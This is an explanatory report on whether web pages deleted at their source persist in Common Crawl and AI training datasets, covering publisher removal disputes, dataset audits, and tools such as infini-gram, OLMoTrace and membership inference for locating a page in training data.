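In September 2025, Common Crawl launched a public opt-out registry listing every legal request it had received from website owners, to alert users of its data, many of whom had not known about the requests (Common Crawl, 2025). Common Crawl has since marked the announcement as obsolete, but the registry is still in use. In *Common Crawl Foundation*, an update posted to its forum on 7 June 2026, Skrenta (2026) said that the foundation was continuing to refine and develop the registry. The obsolete label seems to apply only to the blog post, since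 Common Crawl also put it on *Introducing the Common Crawl Errata Page for Data Transparency* (Vaughan, 2024) and has continued to update the errata page announced there.

Tobitt (2026), in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*, reported that the list included the *Guardian*, the *Financial Times*, the Associated Press and *Le Monde*, as well as a single entry from the News/Media Alliance, an American trade body, that covered more than 900 news websites.

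Joining the registry stops CCBot from crawling a site in future. A robots.txt rule does the same, as Greg Lindahl of Common Crawl told Nayak (2025) in *Inquiry Regarding Missing Websites in Common Crawl*. Neither affects the captures that Common Crawl already has. Makers of derived datasets could use the registry to discard old captures from the listed sites, but Common Crawl does not require them to.

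The man in the invented case also could not join the registry himself, because it lists websites whose owners have complained, and he owns none of the sites that carried the report. If the newspaper joined on his behalf, a conscientious dataset maker might drop everything from the newspaper's domain, including thousands of articles that nobody had asked to remove.

### Publishers turn to lawyers

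In April 2026 the News/Media Alliance wrote to Skrenta at Common Crawl on behalf of its members. According to its *Letter to Common Crawl 4.29.2026* (2026), some members had sent removal requests more than two and a half years earlier without result. The Alliance asked Common Crawl to remove publishers' content swiftly on request, to ban the use of its archive for AI in its terms of use, and to put a clear warning on the registry. The link to the registry was then one of 27 at the bottom of Common Crawl's home page, and the Alliance found nothing on the registry telling users not to use the listed sites' content.

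The Alliance also pointed to a clause in Common Crawl's terms of use that reserves the right to "remove any Crawled Content at any time and for any reason". The clause fits poorly with the claim that removal is impossible, although having the right to remove content doesn't mean there is a practical way to do it.

The dispute is partly about money. OpenAI and Anthropic each gave Common Crawl $250,000 in 2023. Skrenta described donations from AI companies as a small fraction of what the organisation needs to operate. The Alliance calculated from tax filings that over 60% of the money donated in 2024 came from donors closely connected with AI companies or data brokers. Both could be true, since the first is a share of running costs and the second is a share of total donations. Skrenta says no donor has any control over what Common Crawl collects or removes.

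In June 2026, lawyers for Digital Content Next, which represents many large American publishers, sent Common Crawl a cease-and-desist letter. They told Common Crawl to stop collecting, keeping or sharing members' protected content and to remove what was already in its datasets. They wrote that Common Crawl had in some cases confirmed that it was following removal instructions, and had said only after long delays that technical costs prevented it from doing so. They were considering whether such assurances amounted to fraudulent or negligent misrepresentation. Skrenta declined to comment on the letter when Tobitt asked.

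Both groups are defending copyright, which belongs to publishers rather than to the people they write about. If they succeed, the arrest report might be removed from the archive along with several million other articles. If a publisher settles for payment instead, the report could just as well stay in the archive.

Common Crawl has made its data easier to get. Since June it has released a stable version of its downloading program and a tool that turns WARC files into ordinary zip files. It has also been experimenting with a second official copy of its 2026 releases on Hugging Face, alongside the main one on Amazon's servers, so any removal would now have to cover both.

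### Could Common Crawl rewrite its files?

A program can remove a record from a WARC file by copying all the other records into a new file. The copied records stay valid because each has its own length and digests. Web archivists already have software for this kind of work. *WARCbench* (Cremona and Mukk, 2026) describes a free tool for transforming and recombining WARC files, which the team behind Perma.cc, a web archiving service, released in June 2026.

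Rewriting WARC files can introduce mistakes. Boxman (2024), in *Combine individual downloaded warc.gz files?*, described trying to merge millions of small WARC files from Common Crawl into larger ones. Some of the records then failed their digest checks. Common Crawl would need to verify every file it rewrote, but it could automate this fairly easily using the digests.

The index would cause more trouble because it lists where each record starts. If Common Crawl cut the arrest report's 40,000 bytes out of file 225, every later record in the file would start 40,000 bytes earlier. A page that had started at byte 300,040,000 would now start at 300,000,000, but the index would still list the old position. Common Crawl would have to recalculate the positions for the rest of that file. Alternatively, it could replace the report with an empty record padded to the same length, which would leave the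 other positions unchanged. It would then do the same for the text in the WET file and the title in the WAT file.

Removing one page is therefore a small job, but removing a whole publisher is much more work because Common Crawl spreads each site's pages over many files. If a newspaper had 5,000 pages in the July 2026 release, each in a different WARC file, Common Crawl would have to rewrite 5,000 files, or 5% of the release, with more than 4 TiB of compressed data. One registry entry alone includes over 900 sites, so Common Crawl would probably have to rewrite nearly every file. It would make sense to collect requests and process each release once, but Common Crawl would still have to go through thirteen years of releases. Skrenta's point about a small team and an archive of many petabytes (thousands of tebibytes) is reasonable, but it concerns the cost of removal, and Common Crawl could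 have explained that to publishers in 2023.

If Common Crawl rewrote a release, two researchers who cited it might also have used different data, and scientists might be unable to repeat old experiments. This is probably part of what Skrenta means by integrity. Common Crawl could limit the damage by giving each rewritten release a new version number and publishing the date of the change, as software developers do. Even then, nobody could reproduce results that depended on the removed pages, but that is true of any real removal.

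Common Crawl has left many known faults in its old releases uncorrected. Its *Errata* lists them, including four truncated WAT files from March 2017 and a bug that garbled some non-English text in WET files until late 2016. This supports Skrenta's account that Common Crawl treats published files as unchangeable. However, the releases from 2008 to 2012 use an older file format, and Common Crawl intends to convert them to match the rest. Sebastian Nagel, one of its engineers, told Quanyi (2025), in *Looking for 2008–2013 Common Crawl data*, that the work was on its list but would take some time. Converting those releases would mean writing new versions of old captures, and Common Crawl could leave out pages as it did so.

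Software Heritage, the archive of computer code, deletes material even though its records are much more tightly connected than those in a WARC file, which makes removal harder. The identifier it gives a folder depends on the identifiers of everything inside. Software Heritage's *Alterations of the Software Architecture Archive* describes the procedure. Staff first identify the objects a removal affects and save them in an encrypted bundle, in case they need to restore them. They then delete the objects from the main storage, the search index, the caches and the other systems that keep copies.

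Common Crawl's files are "immutable" because the organization has chosen to manage them that way, and the WARC format does not require it. The choice has advantages for research, and reversing it would be expensive.

### Copies already downloaded

A rewritten release would not change the copies that people had already downloaded, or the derived datasets they had made from them.

Software Heritage's deletions also do not pass automatically to the organisations that run full copies of its archive, according to its *Takedown notices on mirrors*. Each operator reviews the request under its own country's law and may decide to keep the material. Software Heritage at least has a relationship with these operators, whereas anyone can download Common Crawl's files.

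A rewrite would matter most for future datasets, because developers still go back to old releases and would no longer get the arrest report from Common Crawl. If the request had come in 2022, when the newspaper deleted its story, a prompt rewrite could have kept Common Crawl's copy out of any dataset built from a fresh download in 2023.

Common Crawl could also tell earlier downloaders what to delete. Every WARC record has a unique identifier, and since July 2026 the index for new releases has included it. If Common Crawl published a list of the removed records' identifiers, a cooperative company could find those records in its own copy and erase them. But anyone else with an old copy could use the list to find the pages that people had wanted removed.

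## What removed material has been found in training sets

To show that a dataset built from old captures contains deleted material, a researcher must find the material in the dataset and establish that the source had removed it. Most auditors search only the dataset. The passports or racist text they find may still be online at the source.

The best evidence of deletion comes from message boards, where posts disappear on a known schedule or leave a visible gap. The evidence for ordinary web pages is weaker. The Washington Post's analysis of C4 found text from many sites that had since gone offline, but a site can close for reasons unrelated to its content.

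### Image links and stored text

The largest public datasets for training image generators are lists of image addresses and captions rather than the images themselves. LAION-5B, which the German non-profit LAION released in 2022, lists 5.85 billion images, and DataComp CommonPool, released a year later, lists 12.8 billion. The makers of both took the addresses and captions from Common Crawl. Each caption is the short description that a web page supplies for the image. To get the images, a developer runs a program that visits every address and downloads whatever is there.

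Suppose a school deletes a pupil's photo in 2024. A developer who ran the download program in 2023 already has the photo, but one who runs it in 2025 gets an error message. Both get the pupil's name if it is in the caption, because the list includes captions. A text corpus such as C4 stores the text itself, so a developer who downloads it today gets the same text as one who downloaded it years ago.

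A site also has another chance to refuse when a dataset is a list of links. CommonPool's download program ignores robots.txt, but it follows a similar instruction that a server can attach to an individual image.

Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, measured how many of CommonPool's links had stopped working. In April 2025 they ran the standard download program on a random sample of 12.8 million entries, or 0.1% of the dataset. Every image had been available when CommonPool's makers collected them in March 2023, but 21.4% of the downloads, about 2.7 million images, now failed. The dataset still contained the captions for all the missing images.

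Many of those images still existed. In about 19% of the failures, the site denied access, and some of those images opened normally when the researchers visited the address themselves. Another 35% were dead links, nearly a million entries in the sample and, if the sample is typical, nearly a billion in the full dataset. Some sites had probably just moved their images to new addresses. Even so, CommonPool retains captions for a very large number of images that are no longer where its makers found them.

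The researchers also checked whether sensitive images disappear more often, but the results are only weak evidence of deliberate deletion. Images whose captions mentioned invoices, credit cards or social security numbers had slightly higher failure rates than average, while images whose captions mentioned résumés had much lower rates.

### Personal documents in CommonPool

Hong and colleagues mainly wanted to find out what personal information CommonPool contained. They used one program to read text inside the images and another to flag names, identity numbers and similar details. The second program often mistook random digits for account numbers, so the researchers checked the flagged images by hand before counting them.

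Pictures found in training data show credit cards with the holder's name and security code, driving licences, passports and birth certificates. One picture showed an unconscious child in a hospital bed, with the child's full name and medical condition in the caption.

The researchers made their most careful count for résumés and cover letters. A keyword search produced 3,770 candidates, of which 3,634 downloaded. They judged 805 of these legible and not obviously fake. They then looked for the people online and confirmed 168 by finding a LinkedIn profile or other public source that matched the document on at least three details. From this they estimated that the whole dataset contains between 136,000 and 200,000 such documents. Some of the résumés disclosed a disability, a criminal record or the birth dates of the applicant's children.

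This method misses documents that are no longer at their listed addresses. The researchers had to download each image to inspect it, so every résumé they confirmed was still online in April 2025, and any that had been taken down were among the failed downloads.

However, a person may have deleted the original without affecting the copy that CommonPool links to. Of the 168 résumés, 107 came from Bing and Pinterest image servers. In another case, the researchers traced a military document showing a social security number to a social media account in the same person's name. CommonPool linked to a copy on a different site, which would have stayed up even if the account's owner had deleted the post. The researchers tried to date the résumés' URLs with the Wayback Machine, but it had records for only 70 of them.

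### Children's photos and abuse images in LAION-5B

In 2024, the campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch found more than 170 photos of children from ten Brazilian states in LAION-5B, the oldest from the mid-1990s, according to PetaPixel's *Brazilian Children’s Photos and Personal Details Found in AI Training Data Set* (2024). A month later, Human Rights Watch's *Australia* (2024) reported another 190, from every Australian state and territory. One showed two boys aged three and four in front of a mural, and its caption gave their full names and preschool.

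For each country, Human Rights Watch reviewed less than 0.0001% of the dataset, or fewer than 5,850 entries. More than 3% of the entries it reviewed for Australia were therefore photos of Australian children. A random sample would be very unlikely to produce that share, so the reviewers probably searched for pages likely to contain such photos. Their counts show that the dataset contained the photos but can't be used to estimate how many it contained in total.

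Human Rights Watch could not find certain photos on the public versions of the sites they came from, which suggests that they may have been deleted. A site may have removed the page but left the image file on its server, where the old address still worked. Alternatively, the public may never have been able to browse to the photos. LAION-5B included a still from a YouTube video of teenagers that had been marked "unlisted" by its maker, so it did not appear in YouTube's search results but anyone with the link could watch it. Human Rights Watch's report does not distinguish withdrawn photos from ones that were always hard to find.

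Human Rights Watch (2024) reported that LAION confirmed the Brazilian photos were in the dataset and promised to remove them. LAION also argued that children and their guardians were responsible for taking the photos off the internet, and that this was the most effective protection. This is partly right because the dataset is a list of links, so deleting a file stops later downloads from that address. But deletion doesn't remove copies that developers have already downloaded, and LAION's argument assumes that a family can get every site with a copy to cooperate. Hong and colleagues describe a similar response to someone who found their own medical records through the dataset. One of the dataset's creators replied that the website was responsible because LAION was not hosting the images.

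The audit with the greatest consequences for LAION came from the Stanford Internet Observatory, whose *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* (December 2023) reported hundreds of known child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B. SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023) put the number at more than 1,000 and noted that the researchers had checked only part of the dataset.

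Most American institutions may not legally view such images, even for research. Investigators therefore rely on perceptual hashing, according to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI. Software computes a short fingerprint from an image and compares it with the fingerprints of images already identified as abuse. A match establishes what the image is without anyone having to look at it again, but not whether the website had deleted its copy. The audit therefore shows that the dataset contained illegal material, but not that the material stayed there after being deleted at its source.

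LAION withdrew its datasets after the report and later published a repaired version of LAION-5B without the links the audit had identified. David Thiel, who led the study, told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset had abuse images unless they had taken extraordinary measures to prevent it. If the websites then deleted those images, the downloaded copies would remain, and an audit of the link list couldn't detect them.

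### Expired 4chan threads

The evidence of deletion is much stronger for 4chan. In *Raiders of the Lost Kek*, Papasavva, Zannettou and colleagues (2020) released 134.5 million posts made between June 2016 and November 2019 on the site's "Politically Incorrect" board, which is notorious for racism and conspiracy theories. When a thread drops off the board, 4chan archives it for seven days and then deletes it permanently. The researchers' program copied each thread during that week. By the time they published the collection in January 2020, 4chan had deleted all the original posts.

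Papasavva and colleagues scored the posts with Perspective, a Google tool that estimates how rude or disrespectful a comment is on a scale from 0 to 1. It gave 37% of the posts a toxicity score above 0.5. Another program found the name of a real or imaginary person in about 13% of the posts. Many of these people were politicians, but they could also include a private person insulted on the board in 2017.

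4chan deleted nearly all of these threads automatically. About 6% of threads had already disappeared when the program tried to copy them, apparently because volunteer moderators had removed them for breaking the rules. The collection is therefore missing much of what moderators removed.

Several people have trained language models on the collection. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a YouTuber and AI researcher, made GPT-4chan by further training GPT-J, an existing open model, on the 4chan posts so that it would imitate the board's users. Bots running the model then wrote more than 30,000 posts on the same board over a few days, according to The Gradient, an online magazine about AI. Hugging Face, which hosted the model, restricted and then disabled access to it. By then people had downloaded it more than 1,400 times, and several had put copies elsewhere.

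frzr-labs' *Yotsuba* is a newer model in the same style, trained on more than two million threads from the collection. A research team also used the posts in pretraining. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) describes training versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on clean text from C4 mixed with varying amounts of 4chan. The mixtures went up to 25% 4chan, a proportion the researchers themselves called exaggerated. They wanted to see how toxic text affected the model's general ability and its ability to recognise toxicity.

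These are the clearest cases of a language model learning from deleted text, because the posts were already gone from 4chan when training began. They are unusual in that the developers chose the material for its offensiveness and said where they got it. They can't be used to estimate how much deleted text has entered commercial models by accident.

### Reddit comments that users later deleted

Reddit data is more typical of what ordinary chatbots are trained on. *The Pushshift Reddit Dataset* (Baumgartner, Zannettou and colleagues, 2020) describes 5.6 billion comments and 652 million posts that Pushshift had collected up to April 2019. When a moderator removes a comment, Reddit stops showing its text and author, so anyone who collects the page afterwards gets only a placeholder.

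*Perceptions of Moderators as a Large-Scale Measure of Online Community Governance* (2024) used Pushshift's earlier copies to recover the text of posts and comments that moderators had removed from 100 communities in 2017 and 2018. It examined whether moderators were hiding criticism of themselves and found that this was extremely rare. However, *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) warns that Pushshift may lack material that users or moderators deleted before the archive could collect it.

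Datasets of online comments can include many that moderators later removed. *Multilingual Content Moderation* (2023) collected comments as they appeared for a week and then checked them again. Moderators had removed 1.87% of the 1.35 million English comments in the training portion, or about 25,000. *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019) assembled a collection made up entirely of removed comments, 4.6 million in ten months, by saving everything Reddit published and requesting it again a day later.

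The proportion of removed material in a dataset grows with time as people withdraw their own posts. *PoliTok-DE* (2025), which describes a TikTok collection made for research rather than for training a model, reports that 39.7% of 743,588 posts about Germany's federal election were unavailable 16 months later. It attributes two thirds of the losses to users who deleted their videos or made them private. Political videos may disappear faster than posts on everyday topics, but in a dataset that is several years old, there has been more time for posts to be withdrawn.

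Developers who train on Reddit often say they exclude deleted comments. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020), which describes a Facebook chatbot, reports 1.5 billion training examples from Pushshift. The chatbot's developers dropped any comment marked as removed or deleted, along with all the replies beneath it.

That rule mostly removes placeholders, because the mark in Pushshift's file records the comment's state when Pushshift last collected it. If Pushshift copies a comment on Monday and the author deletes it on Friday, the file has the full text and no mark, so the comment passes the filter. To catch it, a developer would have to check every comment against Reddit again just before training. The chatbot's training data therefore very probably included comments that their authors had deleted, though it is unclear how many.

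*Dolma* (2024), which documents an open training corpus of three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), describes a similar rule for Reddit text. Its makers discarded documents that users had deleted or moderators had removed. If they relied on marks in stored files, they would also have missed later deletions. They also excluded all text from 26,123 communities that Reddit had banned or that carried adult content. A developer can use a current list of banned communities to filter old copies, which would remove text from a community that Reddit closed in 2020 but not a comment that one person deleted from a community that is still open.

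Newer models can use Reddit less directly. *Olmo 3* (2025) used questions and answers generated from Reddit text in a training stage after pretraining, where they made up 5.9% of the stage's 100 billion tokens. If a comment had already been deleted from Reddit when the questions were generated, a question might still paraphrase it, and a search for the original sentence would miss the paraphrase.

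In June 2025, Reddit sued Anthropic, alleging that the company had trained Claude on users' comments without permission. Reddit says in its complaint that licensed companies must use an interface that notifies them when a user deletes something, according to MediaPost's *Reddit Sues Anthropic For Allegedly Scraping Data To Train Chatbot*. The Decoder reported Reddit's argument that, without such an arrangement, there is no way to confirm whether deleted posts remain in Claude. Anthropic said it disagreed with Reddit, according to Fortune (2025). Reddit's argument does not show that any deleted comment was in the training data.

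### Hate speech in general web text

Audits of Common Crawl have found plenty of hateful text but haven't tested whether it was still online. In *What's in the Box?*, Luccioni and Viviano (2021) took a random 1% of the files in the late 2020 release and filtered them by language, leaving 5.8 million pages. They ran three hate speech detectors on these pages. One flagged any page with at least three offensive phrases. The other two, HateSonar and DELIMIT, are programs that other researchers had trained on labelled examples, mainly from social media.

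Luccioni and Viviano also tested a version of the quality filter that keeps pages resembling good writing. A small language model trained on text such as Wikipedia measures how predictable each page's wording is, and more predictable pages get better scores. They divided their sample into three equal groups by this score and compared the best-scoring and worst-scoring groups.

| Detector | All pages flagged | Best-scoring third | Worst-scoring third |
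|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase count | 6.38% | 6.19% | 8.26% |
| HateSonar | 4.02% | 3.47% | 5.09% |
| DELIMIT | 5.24% | 5.77% | 5.66% |

The filter made little difference to hate speech, and DELIMIT flagged slightly more of it in the best-scoring pages. The filter worked much better on sexual content. The percentages are rough because the detectors often flagged different pages, and HateSonar flagged debates about racial supremacy as well as abuse. Luccioni and Viviano published within months of the release, when most of the pages were probably still on their original sites.

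*Multimodal datasets* (2021) cites a broader audit of a billion Common Crawl addresses. A classifier put 155 million of them in categories that the GDPR treats as sensitive, such as health and religion. It sorted pages by topic, so a page explaining diabetes could count even if it named no patient. This figure, too, does not show how many of the pages had been deleted.

*RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a study of toxic text, examined OpenWebText, an open imitation of GPT-2's training data. Both datasets consist of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The study used Pushshift's files to identify the communities that had shared each link. At least 212,000 documents, or 3% of OpenWebText, came from links shared in communities that Reddit had banned or quarantined (restricted access to). At least 63,000 of these documents were also in GPT-2's training data.

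Reddit had closed some of the communities but did not control the pages they linked to. A news article shared in a banned community could still be on the newspaper's site. The study shows that GPT-2 learned from pages popular in communities Reddit later shut or restricted, but not that the pages' publishers had withdrawn them.

### Defamation and court orders

None of these audits counted pages that a court had found defamatory or had ordered a publisher to remove. Such pages are harder to search for than passports, which have a standard layout, or slurs, which are particular words, because a false accusation can read exactly like a true one. An auditor would need a list of the pages that courts had ruled on, with the dates of removal, and would have to look for each page in the dataset.

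Every method described above would miss the invented arrest report. It contains no slur or identity number, and it was accurate on the day the newspaper published it. Software that flags names would flag the man's along with millions of others, but it wouldn't show that the story had been deleted. An auditor would have to know about the report already and search for its wording or its old URL.

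## How to find out whether a removed page is in a training set

The man in the invented case has an advantage over an auditor because he knows which page he is looking for. How much he can find out depends on whether he still has the old URL, some of the wording, a photo from the article, or only access to a chatbot. Most search tools cover only public datasets, so he can't use them to check a company's private copy.

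### Searching by URL

The man can look up the article's old address in Common Crawl's index. Each release has its own index, so checking many releases takes dozens of requests, but a short script can send them, according to Archivarix's *Common Crawl as an Alternative Data Source for Website Restoration*.

He should check every release from 2018 to 2022, because the crawler may have skipped the page in most of them. Common Crawl (2026) explains that its crawler estimates how often each page changes and returns less often to pages that rarely change. An old arrest report hardly ever changes. One release therefore contains only some of the pages the crawler has collected from a site over the years. Common Crawl keeps a running count of the pages it considers fresh, but so far it publishes this only in a test version of a new index.

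It is harder still to work out what share of a whole site the crawler has captured, since nobody has a complete list of the site's pages. Some sites publish an accurate sitemap. For the rest, three Common Crawl engineers have tried to estimate coverage by comparing crawls with each other. In the simplest model, every page has the same chance *c* of being in any given crawl and the same chance *α* of surviving until the next one. The share of one crawl's pages that turn up again *k* crawls later is then

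$$\text{share seen again}=c\,\alpha^{k}$$

If *c* were 50% and *α* were 98%, 49% of the pages would reappear in the next crawl and about 39% twelve crawls later. Measuring the overlap at two different gaps is enough to solve for both numbers. The engineers also estimated them from how fast new addresses accumulate over successive crawls, and the two methods gave different answers. The model fitted better once they allowed for a core that persists from crawl to crawl. Their Common Crawl analysis counted domains instead of pages, so it can't be used to estimate the odds for one article.

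Common Crawl may hold only part of a site. *Incomplete crawl of a specific website?*, a thread on Common Crawl's forum, reports that a search for NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory found 128,000 addresses in the December 2019 crawl, about a tenth of the number in Google and Bing. The reply was that Common Crawl has to limit the pages it takes from each site. Suganthan Mohanadasan, writing in Search Engine Journal, found 42 of the 97 pages on his own site in the July crawl. One of his articles was in only one of the last twelve crawls, under an address that ended with a newsletter's tracking code. A search for the plain address would have missed it, but a wildcard search, which returns every address that begins the same way, would have found it.

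Even a thorough URL search can give a false negative. Common Crawl has hidden some publishers' captures from its index, as described earlier, and the man may not know the addresses of the two mirrors.

A capture in Common Crawl also doesn't prove that the arrest report reached a training set, because dataset makers discard many pages. He would have to repeat the search in the derived dataset, which he could do only if it recorded where its text came from. In *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues analysed ten datasets but could count web domains in only five, including C4 and RedPajama, an open imitation of the training data for Meta's LLaMA.

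### How a phrase search works

Searching for the article's wording can find a copy at any address, including on a mirror site. But reading through trillions of words for every query would be far too slow.

Infini-gram, a free search engine for training data, solves this with a suffix array. A suffix is everything from a given point in a text to its end. Take the seven-word text "police held him and police released him". It has seven suffixes, one starting at each word, and a program can sort them alphabetically:

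| Place in sorted list | Suffix | Starts at word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | and police released him | 4 |
| 2 | held him and police released him | 2 |
| 3 | him | 7 |
| 4 | him and police released him | 3 |
| 5 | police held him and police released him | 1 |
| 6 | police released him | 5 |
| 7 | released him | 6 |

The suffix array is the right-hand column: 4, 2, 7, 3, 1, 5, 6. It doesn't need to store the suffixes, since the program can read each one from the original text, starting at the listed position.

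To find "police released", the program goes to the middle of the list and reads "him and police released him". "Police" comes after "him" in the alphabet, so the program skips the first half and goes to the middle of what remains. It soon reaches place 6, which points to word 5. Suffixes that begin with the same phrase are next to each other in the list, so the program can count the matches by finding the first and last. A search for "police" finds two matches, at places 5 and 6.

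Doubling the text adds only one step to a search like this. A trillion tokens take about 40 steps, because 2 multiplied by itself 40 times is roughly a trillion. In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) built suffix arrays for four collections totaling 5 trillion tokens. Sorting the 1.4 trillion tokens of RedPajama took about two days on one large machine. The program could then count any phrase in under 20 milliseconds on average.

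The list of collections in infini-gram's *API Endpoint* has since grown. It includes C4, DCLM and the full training data of several OLMo models, which the Allen Institute for AI publishes along with the models. The man could search all of these for one distinctive sentence from the arrest report.

### Which copies a phrase search misses

*Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a compressed version of the engine whose index is less than half the size of the text. Researchers have used it to index seven complete Common Crawl releases, from January to July 2025, according to infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint*. The newspaper deleted its story in 2022, so a match in one of these releases would mean another site still had a copy in 2025.

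Infini-gram mini finds only exact matches, including capitalization. If a mirror changed "Police arrested" to "Officers arrested", a search for the original sentence would miss the mirror's copy. A search for a shorter phrase from later in the sentence might still find it. A changed name causes the same problem, and is likely in a story about an arrest.

*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) presents a search engine that tolerates such changes. The engine represents each word as a list of numbers, so that words with related meanings have similar lists. Given "police arrested", it would collect words close to "police", such as "officers", and drop any that don't occur in the dataset. It would then add words close to "arrested" and drop the pairs that never occur. This pruning keeps the number of combinations manageable. On a dataset of 1.4 trillion tokens, 95% of searches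 took less than 0.28 seconds.

A looser search also returns more irrelevant results. SoftMatcha 2 gives "gold medal" and "bronze medals" a similarity of 0.62 out of 1, though they are different prizes. First names probably get similar scores, so a search for one man's arrest could return many other people's arrests.

### When the searcher has no copy

To use a phrase search, the man has to know the story's wording. He may have read it only once, in 2018, and not wanted to save it. He can copy a sentence from the Wayback Machine if it has a capture, but if the newspaper has had its captures excluded, he has to work from memory.

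Infini-gram lets him search for combined terms, such as his surname AND "burglary", that occur within 100 tokens of each other. This works well for an unusual name, but if a term has more than 50,000 matches, the program checks only a random 50,000 of them. According to the documentation, the count can then wrongly come out as zero, so a man called Smith could get no results even though the arrest report is in the dataset. The tools in *What's In My Big Data?* also accept combined searches, using an ordinary search engine that lists the documents containing each word.

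A news archive may be a better place to start. *Infini-News* (Lazzaroni, Lasser and Solovev, 2026) makes 1.36 billion articles searchable by phrase. They come from a separate Common Crawl collection that has gathered news continuously since August 2016, which includes the four years when the arrest report was online. The researchers did not remove duplicates, so a search can turn up each site that ran the same story. Coverage favours outlets with machine-readable news feeds, so a small local paper without one may be missing.

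For each match, Infini-News can return the full article, the publication and crawl dates, and the identifier of the original WARC record. The man could recover the exact text this way and then search for it in C4 or DCLM. But an employer who knows his name could find the deleted story just as easily.

### Searching for an image

If the arrest report included a photo of the man, he can search LAION's captions for his name or its links for the newspaper's web address. Neither search will find a copy that another site republished with a caption that omits his name.

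Have I Been Trained, a website that opened in 2022, also lets people search LAION by similarity. It uses CLIP, a model that converts an image into a list of numbers that reflects what the image shows. The site compares the numbers for an uploaded picture with those for the images in the dataset and returns the closest matches. The search can find a cropped or resized copy. It can also find a photo that has gone offline if someone computed its numbers before then, but it will return only a dead link and a caption.

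According to The Decoder's *A new website makes AI training images searchable*, an artist known as Lapine found a photo of her face in the LAION dataset. A doctor had taken it in 2013 for her medical file, the only use she had agreed to. She didn't know the photo was online, so she could not have searched for its URL. Journalists at Ars Technica then found thousands of similar patient photos in the dataset.

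If the man has only a recent selfie, the match with a 2018 photo will be less reliable. A search also covers just one version of the dataset, so searching LAION's repaired version will not show what people downloaded before the repair.

### Provenance records and the EU's public summaries

Someone who can't search a training set may be able to read documentation about it. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, traces the sources and licences of training datasets. Its records help developers choose a dataset, but they describe collections rather than single pages.

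A content identifier applies to a single work. Software computes an International Standard Content Code (ISCC) from the work itself, and similar works get similar codes. If dataset makers published a code for every document, the man could compute one from a saved copy of the arrest report and look for close matches, which might include an edited version on a mirror. So far the codes are more useful to people who want others to find their work. Common Crawl mentions a registry that uses them for 6.5 million open works, which anyone may reuse.

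The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's template for this summary has sections for public datasets, licensed and other private data, crawled pages, users' data and AI-generated text. One of the more detailed examples is the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers Apertus 1.5, an open model trained on 17 trillion tokens.

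The Apertus summary lists its large datasets, including several made from Common Crawl, and links to a full list. It confirms that crawlers collected some of the data but does not name the sites they visited. The institute removed data, including captures going back to 2013, from websites that had opted out of common AI crawlers by January 2025. If the invented newspaper had opted out by then, its copy of the arrest report should be gone, but the mirrors' copies could remain.

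The man can't learn from the summary whether his page was in the data, and he couldn't learn it from a list of domains either. If the newspaper's domain were on the list, he would know that some of its pages were in the data, but not which ones had passed the filters. If the domain were missing, the text could still have come from a mirror.

He does learn from the summary where to look. The datasets are public, and the institute publishes or promises to publish the code that filters them, so a well-equipped researcher could rebuild the training data and search it. A company that trains on its own private crawl could fill in the same template, but he would have no data to search.

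### Tracing a chatbot's answer

If the man only has access to a chatbot, he can ask it about himself and see whether the answer resembles the article. If the chatbot uses an OLMo model, he can then check the answer against the training data with OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), which is built on infini-gram.

OLMoTrace finds the longest stretches of a model's answer that occur word for word in the training data. It multiplies the frequencies of the words in each stretch and keeps the stretches with the lowest results, because a common phrase like "in the middle of the night" could come from many sources. It then shows up to ten documents for each stretch, usually with the address of the original web page. This takes about four and a half seconds for an average answer. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, reports that OLMoTrace also works with the newer Olmo 3.

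A match shows that the text is in the training data, but not that the model took its answer from that document. The absence of a match is much weaker evidence, because the model may have paraphrased the arrest report or declined to discuss the man at all, leaving nothing to trace. Small changes can also hide a source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. Each new name broke a long match into short pieces that many other documents shared, so the true source no longer ranked first. Changing a name in a news story would probably have the same effect.

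### Membership inference

OLMoTrace needs the full training data, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish. Without that data, researchers can try membership inference, which uses a model's outputs to judge whether a particular text was in its training data.

Because training makes the words of a passage more probable, a tester can run the arrest report through the model and measure how well the model predicts each word. The trouble is that any model trained on plenty of news will predict "police arrested a man on Tuesday" quite well. To correct for this, a tester can subtract the score from a reference model, which is as similar as possible but has not seen the text:

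$$\text{gain}(d)=L_{\text{target}}(d)-L_{\text{reference}}(d)$$

Here *L* is the average log-probability per token that a model assigns to document *d*. A large gain suggests that the target model was trained on the document.

Good reference models take a lot of compute to train, and one of the strongest methods requires many of them. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) scaled up this method in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained reference models on more than 20 billion tokens from C4 and tested models of up to a billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards.

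Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, tested the method under unusually favourable conditions. They repeated the final 50-billion-token stage of pretraining for OLMo 2 1B, whose developer had published the exact order of its training data, and inserted one document chosen at random from each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents. The published model had seen the same data in the same order without the insertions, so it was a nearly perfect reference.

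Training on a document once had a clear average effect. In 85.4% of pairs of documents that were new to the model, the inserted one had the larger gain. But the effect varied too much between documents to reliably show whether the model had been trained on a particular one. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen documents, the test caught only 3.8% of the documents the model had been trained on.

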